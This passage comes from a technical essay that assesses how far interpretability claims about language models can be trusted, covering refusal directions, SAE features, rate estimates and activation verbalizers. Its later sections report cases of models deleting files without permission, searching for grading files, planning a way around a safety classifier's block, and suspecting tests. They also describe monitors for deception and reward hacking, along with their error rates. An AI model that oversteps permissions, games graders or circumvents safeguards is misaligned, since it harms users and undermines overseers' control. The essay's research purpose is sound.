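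The refusal direction is therefore steerable, and the models use it, but how much they depend on it varies. After the same edit, Llama 2 7B carried out 80% of harmful requests without its default system prompt, but only 23% with it.

The word "single" in the paper's title has held up less well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, removing it made the model answer harmful ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. They found several such directions, as well as cones, which are sets of directions in which any mixture with positive weights also controls refusal. Some of the directions were independent even under a strict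 test, which required that removing one not affect the model's use of another.

The original direction also seems to have included more than refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it reduced the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing the direction that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised reduced the score only to 51.4. Averaging removes random differences between harmful and harmless prompts but keeps consistent ones, such as topic or tone.

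*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering with any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This suggests that the kinds have a common core.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or for something without a simple name. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some prompts designed to bypass safety training suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

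So the claim that these models have a direction that controls refusal stands, and the claims that it is the only one and that it means "refusal" are much weaker. Neither weakness would be fixed by better feature activations. (Whether the direction explains one particular refusal is a separate question.)

### The toxic persona feature

Researchers discovered in 2025 that training GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause at OpenAI with an SAE of 2.1 million features. They proceeded as follows:

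1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose averages had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They read the texts on which those ten fired most strongly and named the features.

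The feature with the largest effect was named "toxic persona" because it fired on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

The first two steps use feature activations only to choose which features to test. If the SAE had missed many instances of toxic speech, a relevant feature might not have been tested, but those errors could not have made an irrelevant direction produce malicious answers in step 3.

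There is strong evidence that the direction is steerable. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal.

The evidence that misaligned models use the direction is good but less direct. Subtracting a fixed amount of the direction can do more than cancel the activation already present, so a large enough push away from the toxic persona might offset misalignment caused by another feature. This is less likely because the toxic persona feature's average activation rose in the misaligned models.

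The toxic persona feature is probably not the whole explanation. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature produced the same mixture of bad behaviour as any of the misaligned models.

### Whether the names depend on activations

A serious objection is that researchers name an SAE feature by reading the texts on which it fires most. If feature activations are unreliable, the name might be wrong, and the claim that Claude represents the Golden Gate Bridge would still depend on activations. Of the three examples, the objection applies to all but the refusal direction, which got its name from labelled prompts.

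The usual reply is that a feature's name depends only on its precision among its strongest firings. Suppose a French feature fires on 600 of 1,000 French tokens and also fires weakly on 400 English ones. Its sensitivity and precision are both 60%, which would be poor for a claim about any one token. But someone who reads the 20 strongest firings sees only French, because the feature didn't fire on the 400 missed tokens and fired too weakly on the English ones for them to make the list. Templeton and colleagues found that precision was high among the strongest firings, and Huang and colleagues found that strong firings were the most likely to survive a paraphrase.

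Once the feature has a name, we can test the direction by projecting activations from new French and English texts onto it. If the name was a bad guess, it should fail this test.

This reply is right about sensitivity, but it makes naming sound easier than it is. The 20 strongest texts may have several things in common. If they are all French recipes, precision is 100% for "French", "recipe" and "French recipe".

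The toxic persona feature illustrates the problem. The texts that activated it most strongly included wartime airmen joking about shooting at mansions and a news report on awards for sexist remarks. Wang and colleagues note that the highest activations often didn't fall on the words that revealed the bad character. "Toxic persona" is a reasonable summary of such texts, but not the only possible one. The steered model's behaviour supports the name better than the texts do, as does the work of Vetter and colleagues, who traced their own features back to web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

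Features that fire on similar texts can also play different roles in the model. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of a model's layers. Both fired on the word "green" and seemed to have the same meaning. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature concerned the codes that computers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

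The researchers then took ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to find it. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and 0.355 when also given the words and later features that each one promoted. The strongest texts can therefore suggest that a direction is related to green, but they are a poor guide to what the model uses it for.

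### The "reasoning" features

Some researchers have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features do represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature, which might include "wait" or "let", into text without reasoning.

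This significantly raised the activations of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects, because it counts any significant rise of at least 0.2 standard deviations, whether or not the feature went from inactive to active. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the one with the largest effect. If we count only rises of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range in their main results is 23% to 66%.

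A genuine French feature would fail this test, because inserting three French words into an English text adds some French and should raise the feature's activation. The test is informative only for concepts that are supposed to be more than their typical words, such as reasoning, since a text doesn't contain reasoning just because it contains "wait".

Ma and colleagues put 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

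- texts without reasoning on which the feature's activation rose above half its maximum on the original reasoning texts
- paraphrases of reasoning on which it stayed below 5% of that maximum

It had up to ten rounds to find them. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

The paraphrases alone are weak evidence against the names. They test sensitivity, which a name doesn't require, and paraphrasing makes many SAE features stop firing anyway. The texts without reasoning are stronger evidence against the names, because they made features fire strongly where the concept was absent. Strong firings had high precision in the original collection of texts only because reasoning and its typical phrases nearly always occurred together there.

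The reply to the naming objection must therefore also require a feature's strong firings to be precise on texts that separate the concept from its usual signs, such as reasoning without "let's break down" and "let's break down" without reasoning. The number of misses matters little, but their pattern can help test the name. If a feature misses exactly the reasoning that lacks a certain phrase, it is probably a feature for the phrase, whereas random misses are not evidence about the name.

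Ma and colleagues also give a reason why sparse codes might favour such phrases. Suppose that reasoning text always adds 1 along a fixed "wait" direction, while the reasoning itself adds a vector of about the same length, spread randomly over 100 other directions that vary from text to text, with an amount of about 0.1 along each. Even with a perfect dictionary, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$ subtracts 0.2 from the size of every amount and sets anything smaller to zero. The amount for "wait" falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared length. The reasoning keeps only about 1%, because few of its amounts exceed 0.2.

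These results don't rule out that the models represent reasoning. They might do so with many directions together, which Ma and colleagues explicitly leave open. They also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the features, each at twice its natural maximum. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two drops are large, though the abstract describes the changes as minimal. The drops don't show what the features represent, since a strong enough push in almost any direction can damage a model's performance.

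### Comparing learned directions with random ones

A direction might also pass the usual tests because the tests are too easy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by training SAEs in which they had fixed some parts at random values. These are their results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 features:

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature | Causal editing score |
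|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Completely random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how accurately texts were classified by properties such as topic or sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The causal editing test measures whether one fact about a city, such as its country, can be changed without changing others, such as its language. Features in the second row were also nearly as easy to describe as those of the fully trained SAE, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90.

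Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This is convincing for the classification test. For almost any topic, someone who picks the best of 74,000 directions will find one that happens to correlate with it, so a fair test would compare the chosen feature with the best of 74,000 random ones.

The near-tie in causal editing is easier to misread, because the directions in the second row aren't really random. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature. A typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.02. In the earlier calculation for Gemma 2 2B, a direction with a cosine of 0.6 would still rank a token with the concept above one without it about 98% of the time. The second row may therefore mean that directions can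 be useful without being very accurate.

Completely random directions did clearly worse at editing, scoring 0.56. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving the others. In a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish good directions from bad ones there. The test also edits many features at once, so it is weak evidence about any single direction.

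Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of the directions, while the other three types found almost none. The TopK result shows that directions can be easier to find than codes, since by the estimate in the section on ambiguous activations, reliably identifying 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, twice as many as there were. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% of the directions and the other types found 7% to 9%, mostly those of the common features. All four types still explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction was again a poor guide to how many directions an SAE had found.

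### What counts as a good direction

These results suggest that the controls should be fairly strict, though the standards for the direction itself can be fairly loose. Projections onto a readable direction should separate new texts that contain the concept from new texts that don't, including those that contain only its usual signs. They should also separate these texts better than projections onto the best of a comparable number of random directions.

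Adding a steerable direction should produce the specific behaviour that the concept implies, at a strength that leaves the model coherent. Random vectors of the same length should not have this effect. If the model also uses the direction, removing it should change behaviour on many inputs where the concept matters and change little elsewhere. The refusal direction comes closest to meeting this last standard, although removing it also changed results on TruthfulQA.

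A direction can be good even if it isn't the only one for its concept or another training run produces a different one. It can also be some distance from the model's true direction, if one exists.

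## Claims about rates and averages

The claim that French is active on 4% of tokens is about many inputs, as a claim of representation is. To support it, we have to decide for each token whether French was active and then count, as well as having a good direction. We can still get an accurate figure when many of these decisions are wrong, as long as we know how often they are wrong.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

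Suppose a concept is present on 1% of tokens. A feature for it has a sensitivity of 80%, and it also fires on 0.5% of the tokens without the concept. A million tokens then look like this:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 8,000 | 4,950 | 12,950 |
| Feature doesn't fire | 2,000 | 985,050 | 987,050 |

The feature fires on about 1.3% of tokens, and only 62% of its firings are right, which is poor evidence about any one token. But the true rate is easy to recover. If $p$ is the true rate, $s$ the sensitivity, $f$ the false-firing rate and $q$ the observed rate, then

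$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.01295-0.005}{0.8-0.005} = 0.01$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction doesn't show which 8,000 of the 12,950 firings are correct.

With a million independent tokens, chance would move this estimate by only about 0.014 percentage points. Mistakes about $s$ and $f$ are more serious, because more tokens don't reduce them:

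| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-firing rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 1.00% (correct) |
| 70% | 0.5% | 1.14% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.89% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 0.75% |
| 80% | 1.3% | 0% |

The false-firing rate matters most for a rare concept, because tokens without the concept far outnumber tokens with it, here by 99 to 1. If we don't know the false-firing rate, we can't rule out that the concept never occurs, even though the feature fires on 1.3% of tokens. In 2,000 labelled tokens without the concept, we would expect about ten false firings, give or take three. That still leaves an uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points when we estimate the concept's true rate of 1%.

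### Why hidden vectors can determine a rate

In principle, the hidden vectors can be enough to work out a rate without any labels. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, they determine how often each concept is active, even though they leave individual tokens ambiguous. To see why, let $\Psi$ be the logarithm of the characteristic function $\varphi$. Wang and Seigal use the fact that these functions add up when the sources are independent. For French, cooking and law, this gives

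$$\Psi_h(u_1,u_2) = \Psi_F(u_1) + \Psi_C(u_2) + \Psi_L\!\left(\tfrac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

If we subtract the values at $(u_1,0)$ and $(0,u_2)$, French and cooking cancel out:

$$\Psi_h(u_1,u_2)-\Psi_h(u_1,0)-\Psi_h(0,u_2) = \Psi_L\!\left(\tfrac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}\right)-\Psi_L\!\left(\tfrac{u_1}{\sqrt2}\right)-\Psi_L\!\left(\tfrac{u_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

We can calculate the left side from the data. Two candidates for $\Psi_L$ that satisfy this equation can differ only by a linear function, which corresponds to adding a constant to every amount of law. Sparsity fixes the constant because law is absent from most tokens, so the distribution of its amounts has a spike, which must be at zero. The height of the spike is the share of tokens without law. Once we know $\Psi_L$, the same equations give the corresponding functions for French and cooking.

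Real data are messier. When one source is Gaussian, Wang and Seigal's proof allows two candidates to differ by a polynomial as well. A squared term in that polynomial corresponds to Gaussian noise moving from one source to another. In their counterexample, the first source is exponential in one version and has Gaussian noise added to it in the other. Such noise would blur the spike at zero. The argument also requires the concepts to be independent. Researchers who use SAEs count firings instead of attempting this calculation.

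### Adding up probabilities

Counting how often a feature fires discards the uncertainty in ambiguous cases. For example, at the ambiguous point $(2,1)$ in the plane, the probability that cooking was active is 0.82. For 1,000 tokens at that point, the L1 penalty always selects the legal text, so the count for cooking is 0. If a rule always picks the more likely explanation, the count is 1,000. Adding up the probabilities gives 820, which is correct on average.

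This works in general because the average probability of a concept over all tokens equals its true rate. In the million-token example, each firing has a 0.618 probability of being right, and each token without a firing has about a 0.002 probability of containing the concept. The probabilities sum to 8,000 over the firings and 2,000 over the other tokens, for a total of 10,000, or 1% of all tokens.

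However, the probabilities depend on the base rate in the collection where we calculated them. Suppose we reuse them on a second collection, where the concept is present on 2% of tokens. The feature fires on 2.09% of these tokens, and the probabilities add up to only 1.5% of tokens. The correction formula gives 2%, because it uses $s$ and $f$, which may well be the same in both collections. It is therefore safer to compare collections using the formula, or to recalculate the probabilities for each one.

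SAE feature activations aren't probabilities. To interpret them as probabilities, someone would have to label tokens at different activation levels and measure how often the concept was present.

### Comparing two groups

If a feature has the same error rates in two groups of texts, we can tell which group has more of the concept without knowing $s$ or $f$. The difference between the observed rates is $(s-f)$ times the true difference, so in the example above, a true difference of 1 point appears as 0.795 points.

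Unequal error rates can make a concept seem more common in one collection than in another when its true rate is the same in both. Suppose the concept is present on 1% of tokens in each collection, but the feature's sensitivity is only 50% in the second, because more specific features fire in its place on many tokens. The feature then fires on 0.995% of tokens there, and the concept looks about a quarter less common than in the first. If sensitivity is equal in both collections but the false-firing rate doubles to 1% in the second, the feature fires on 1.79% of tokens there, and the concept looks 38% more common.

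There is a limit to how large such a spurious difference can be. When the true rate is $p$ in both groups, the observed difference is

$$p\,(s_1-s_2) + (1-p)\,(f_1-f_2)$$

The spurious difference is a weighted average of the gaps between the groups in the two error rates, so it can't exceed the larger gap. A spurious difference of 40 points would require at least one error rate to differ by 40 points or more between the groups, whereas a gap of 1 point could be enough to produce a spurious difference of 1 point.

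### Differences between bodies of text

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use SAE features to find how bodies of text differ. They run every document through Llama 3.3 70B and its SAE. For each feature, they record the share of documents in which it fires in each body of text, then subtract one share from the other. In one comparison, they looked for differences between Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts and those of nine other leading models.

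A document counts as containing a concept if the feature fires on even one token, so a small error rate per token can become a large one per document. If false firings were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.5% per token, a 100-token answer without the concept would have a 39% chance of at least one, and a 500-token answer would have a 92% chance. A model that wrote longer answers would then seem to express almost every concept more often. Real false firings probably cluster, which would weaken this effect, but a claim based on these shares of documents would still need the error rate per document for answers of each length.

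Jiang and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they use the features only to suggest differences. They take up to 200 features whose shares differ most, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turns these into at most ten hypotheses. The same model then labels each answer according to whether it has each hypothesized property. By these labels, requests for more context or clarification appeared in Grok-4's answers 45.6 percentage points more often than in those of GPT-5, which had the second-highest rate.

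That figure no longer depends on the SAE's error rates, but it does depend on the judge's. For the whole difference to be spurious, one of the judge's error rates would have to differ by at least 45.6 points between the two models' answers, which is hard to believe. The same list of results includes a 1.2-point difference in sarcastic agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, which could easily be an error if the judge had a slightly lower threshold for marking Gemini's answers as sarcastic.

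Jiang and colleagues also compared features directly with the judge on chatbot answers, biology abstracts and general text. The F1 scores were similar on all three, and they concluded that the features are fairly robust to a change of subject. Rates may still not be comparable, because the same F1 can come from opposite kinds of error. At an F1 of 0.8, a feature whose only errors are false firings gives a rate 1.5 times the true one, and a feature whose only errors are misses gives two thirds of it. If a feature had the first kind of error on one body of text and the second kind on another, a concept equally common in both would look 2.25 times as common in the first. Comparing rates requires the sensitivity and the false-firing rate for each body of text.

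### How often a model suspects a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports evidence that the model "privately considers the possibility that it's being tested" in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic considers this rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

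The 29% comes from an activation verbalizer, not from SAE features. The verbalizer is an earlier version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe the content of a single hidden vector in words. The researchers removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing, applied the verbalizer to the vector just before each of the model's turns, and graded whether the description suggested a test.

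The rate of suspicion depends heavily on whether it is measured per turn, per conversation branch, or per investigation. Of the individual turns, 83.0% showed no sign of suspicion, 9.4% were unclear, and 7.6% showed suspicion either internally or in writing. The 29% figure (28.7% before rounding) is the share of branches with unspoken suspicion on at least one turn, where a branch is one conversation as the model saw it. Most full investigations, which can contain several branches, had at least one sign of it. Anthropic suggests that this may be partly because some investigations ended with a "debrief" that discussed testing more openly.

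To estimate the false-positive rate, Anthropic ran the method on a control set of 465 transcripts of its staff's coding sessions. The method flagged suspicion on seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.26%. At that rate, about 1.3% of five-turn branches in the tests would be false positives, too few to matter much. But the rate could be higher in the tests, which include scenarios such as a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace. The verbalizer might describe such a text as a safety test because it reads like one, even if the tested model did not suspect a test. Anthropic also warns that verbalizers can invent details. If the false-positive rate on such material were 3% per turn, about 14% of five-turn branches would be false positives, or half the reported figure.

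The method could also miss many cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card, splits the 7.6% of turns into 6.5% with internal signs only, 0.8% with written signs only and 0.3% with both. So when the model wrote that it might be in a test, the verbalizer detected this only about a quarter of the time. If its general sensitivity were the same and its false-positive rate were 0.26%, the correction formula would give a true rate of about 24% of turns, compared with the 6.8% that the verbalizer detected. This estimate is very rough, because the internal signs may sometimes have appeared only after the point at which the verbalizer read the model's state, and because the 0.3% is a rounded figure based on few cases.

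Anthropic's reassuring conclusion depends mainly on the sensitivity, since false positives would only mean that the model suspected tests less often than reported. The researchers also projected hidden vectors onto a direction for being tested. The results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's, so either at least one of the two methods makes many errors or they measure different things.

Later figures are higher, but they aren't comparable with the 29%. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's figures of 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic's newer scoring method counts a transcript only if a judge decides that the suspicion affected something the model did. Comparing even these four models means assuming that the tools work equally well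 on each. The 11-point gap between the highest and lowest figures may well be real, but the 1-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 means very little.

### Positive emotion before destructive actions

Anthropic also studied coding sessions in which an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions without proper permission, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete. The researchers had made vectors for various emotions by contrasting the model's hidden vectors on stories about characters who felt them. They compared turns just before a destructive action with turns just before a harmless pause for written reasoning, in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, vectors for positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions and for traits such as caution were less active.

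An emotion vector has no encoder, so the natural measure of its activity is a projection. There are then no firings to be right or wrong, and the error comes from interference. If $d$ is the emotion's direction, the difference between the average projections in the two groups is

$$\Delta z + \sum_j (d \cdot d_j)\,\Delta z_j$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the true difference in the average amount of the emotion, and $\Delta z_j$ is the difference in the average amount of another feature $j$.

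As with the refusal direction, averaging removes most of the random interference. Suppose the interference on each projection has a standard deviation of 0.21, as in the earlier estimate for Gemma 2 2B, and the emotion is really 0.05 higher before destructive actions. With 400 turns in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.015, so the effect would be clear. But if we took one turn from each group and guessed that the one with the larger projection came before the destructive action, we would be right only about 57% of the time.

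Averaging does not remove interference that differs consistently between the groups. Suppose a feature for "the task is nearly finished" has a cosine of 0.1 with the emotion vector and is higher by 0.5 before destructive actions. This feature would produce the whole difference of 0.05 without any change in emotion. The size of the sum in the formula is the equivalent of an error rate here, and we would need to know that it is small compared with the measured difference.

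The choice of comparison group is another problem. The model was about to act in one group and about to stop and think in the other, so the averages may distinguish acting from thinking rather than destructive actions from harmless ones. A comparison with turns just before the model took a harmless action without pausing would help to separate these explanations.

Anthropic's steering experiments support the finding. Adding the vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and written reasoning less common, and this result doesn't depend on how accurately projections measure emotion. But it fits either explanation. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion pushes the model to act immediately instead of reasoning first. The difference in averages could also come from a minority of the destructive actions, with the rest following turns that had ordinary levels of positive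 emotion.

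## Claims that a concept was active on a particular token

A claim about one token depends on a single reading, so error can't be averaged out or corrected for as it can when estimating a rate over many tokens.

### What the claim says

If a hidden vector is a sparse sum of feature directions, French was active on a token when the true amount of French in that token's vector was above zero. Nobody can observe this amount. People can observe three other things, and it is easy to mistake any of them for it:

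| What people observe | How it can occur when French is not active | How it can be missing when French is active |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions French. | "She studied French at school" is an English sentence. | A French recipe needn't contain the word "French". |
| The projection on the French direction is high. | Other active features overlap with that direction. | Another active feature points partly the opposite way. |
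| The SAE's French feature fired. | The encoder made an error, or the feature has the wrong name. | A more specific feature fired instead, or the score fell just short of the cutoff. |

### When a feature fires

Suppose the French feature fired on a word. To conclude that the model was representing the word as French, we need three premises:

1. The feature's name correctly describes its direction.
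2. The concept is usually present when the feature fires this strongly on text of this kind.
3. The concept applies to whatever the claim is about.

A feature's label can be badly wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that distinguished Italian from non-Italian examples with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone relying on the label would have drawn the wrong conclusion even when the feature fired correctly.

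The probability that a concept is present when its feature fires depends on how likely the concept was beforehand. A feature that fires on 80% of tokens with the concept and 0.5% of tokens without it is right in only 62% of its firings when the concept is present on 1% of tokens. If we already thought there was a 50% chance that the concept was present on a particular token, the same firing would raise that to 99.4%. In both cases the firing is 160 times as likely with the concept as without it, and this ratio is all the evidence that the firing itself provides.

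The third premise is easy to overlook. A model processing a novel about a swindler may well represent deception. The concept would then be active on those tokens even though the model was not deceiving anyone. A feature activation is a single number, so we can't use it to determine who is deceiving unless the feature is specific to deception by a particular party, such as the model.

### When a feature does not fire

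The inference that a concept was absent because its feature didn't fire is weaker. It holds only if the dictionary has a feature for the concept, that feature covers the form the concept takes on this token, no more specific feature has absorbed it, and the encoder hasn't missed it. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the layer and token on which the SAE was run.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe a feature that covers only one form of a concept. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, a feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French. They then translated "living room" into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English phrase and didn't fire on the French one. It was a feature for English mentions of living rooms, so its failure to fire on a French sentence is almost no evidence that the concept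 is absent.

The absence of a firing is also weaker evidence than a firing. With the same error rates as before, a feature is only about five times as likely not to fire when the concept is absent as when it is present. If we start at a 50% probability that the concept is present, a firing raises it to 99.4%, while no firing lowers it only to 17%.

Anthropic relied on this kind of inference in the Claude Mythos Preview system card. In one session, the model had been told to leave alone some database records that contained the answer it was meant to work out. While fixing a different problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. No concerning features were active as it wrote the search, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental". That is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is the unrelated debugging visible in the transcript. How much the features add depends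 on how often they would fire if a model planned such a search deliberately, and Anthropic gives no figure for this.

### Monitoring training transcripts

Anthropic also used SAE features to search for worrying behaviour during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It did this in five steps:

1. It drew up a list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It found SAE features for them using pairs of contrasting texts, then added other features that had stood out in earlier investigations.
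2. It periodically sampled training transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each feature anywhere in the transcript.
3. It flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
4. An automated system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic removed clusters in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it.
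5. It filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst of them.

Removing the fiction and reading clusters deals with the third premise, but it relies on a judgement about the text. So when Anthropic says that a concept applied to the model's own conduct, that part of the claim doesn't come from the SAE.

The 99th percentile measures how unusual an activation is, not the probability that the concept was present. About 1% of the calibration transcripts pass the cutoff for any given feature, whatever the transcripts contain. If Anthropic had monitored 50 independent features, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would have passed the cutoff for at least one.

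Taking the maximum also favours long transcripts, just as counting a document on the strength of one firing favours long documents.

These problems are minor if the aim is to find transcripts worth reading, because a false flag wastes only some of a reviewer's time. They matter more when someone uses a flagged transcript as evidence of what the model was representing. Anthropic doesn't report error rates for the pipeline, and its published examples had already passed the filtering, so readers can't use them to estimate how often a flag is right.

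### Two flagged episodes

In one episode, the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored and eventually found some that specified the grading criteria. Anthropic's pipeline flagged the transcript because a "strategic manipulation" feature activated during the search.

The commands in the transcript show that the model was looking for grading files. Citing the feature adds the claim that the model represented this search as manipulation. That could be right, but the feature might instead respond to any attempt to gain an advantage, or to text about grading. Measuring the feature on sessions in which the user asks the model to find the grading files would help test this. If it fires just as strongly there, it is probably responding to the subject matter.

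In another episode, a user asked for a code change that involved deleting some files. Because of a bug in the training setup, the model had no tool for deleting them, so it decided to empty them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated while it considered doing so. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes might teach the model to take actions that ignore an implied restriction and that it "internally represents as morally wrong".

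I would put less weight on this reading, because the behaviour gives it less support.

The model's solution was valid, and the user had wanted the files' contents gone. The feature might have been responding to failure or apology, since the model had just found that it couldn't do the task as asked. To check this, Anthropic could rerun the episode with a user message saying that emptying the files is fine. A feature for guilt about breaking a restriction should then become less active, while one for makeshift solutions should not. Even a correct reading would show only that the concept of guilt was active, not that the model felt guilty.

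In a third session, a safety classifier blocked one of Claude's actions. Claude planned a way around the block, and features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired. But Anthropic's activation verbalizer, which describes hidden vectors in words, indicated that Claude considered its plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention itself, not a belief that it was wrong. The guilt feature may need a similar qualification, but the system card gives no verbalizer readings for that episode or for the search for grading files.

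### Describing a hidden vector in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how Anthropic trains these verbalizers. A natural language autoencoder is structured like an SAE, but uses a passage of English in place of the sparse code. The verbalizer turns a hidden vector $h$ into a description, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector $\hat h$. Both first learn from summaries of the text preceding each vector. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ small.

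The finished systems explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden vectors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this score measures the similarity between vectors, not whether the claims in a description are true. The system card warns that verbalizers may invent details.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often this happens in four verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models. They used a language model to split each description into separate claims and compare them with the source text. They also tested whether a language model that saw only the description could answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense:

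| Model whose vectors the verbalizer describes | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description can be mostly false and still useful, because its theme is often right when its details are wrong. In one example, the source text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description was right that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave several invented names. The last column probably overstates the errors about the hidden vectors, since a vector can contain a prediction or an association that isn't in the text.

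Training does little to remove false details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that as few as 2% of the specific claims in one verbalizer's descriptions affected the reconstruction. Training would usually not penalize replacing any of the other claims with a false one.

Anthropic advises trusting themes more than details, and trusting a theme more if it recurs across several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found support for both rules when they checked claims about the input text. But repetition is weaker evidence if the verbalizer often uses the word anyway. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a verbalizer described how fine-tuning had changed models that each had a different target word. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for models with a different target word. Before relying on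 a word like "malicious" in a description of a coding session, we would want to know how often it appears in descriptions of similar but harmless sessions.

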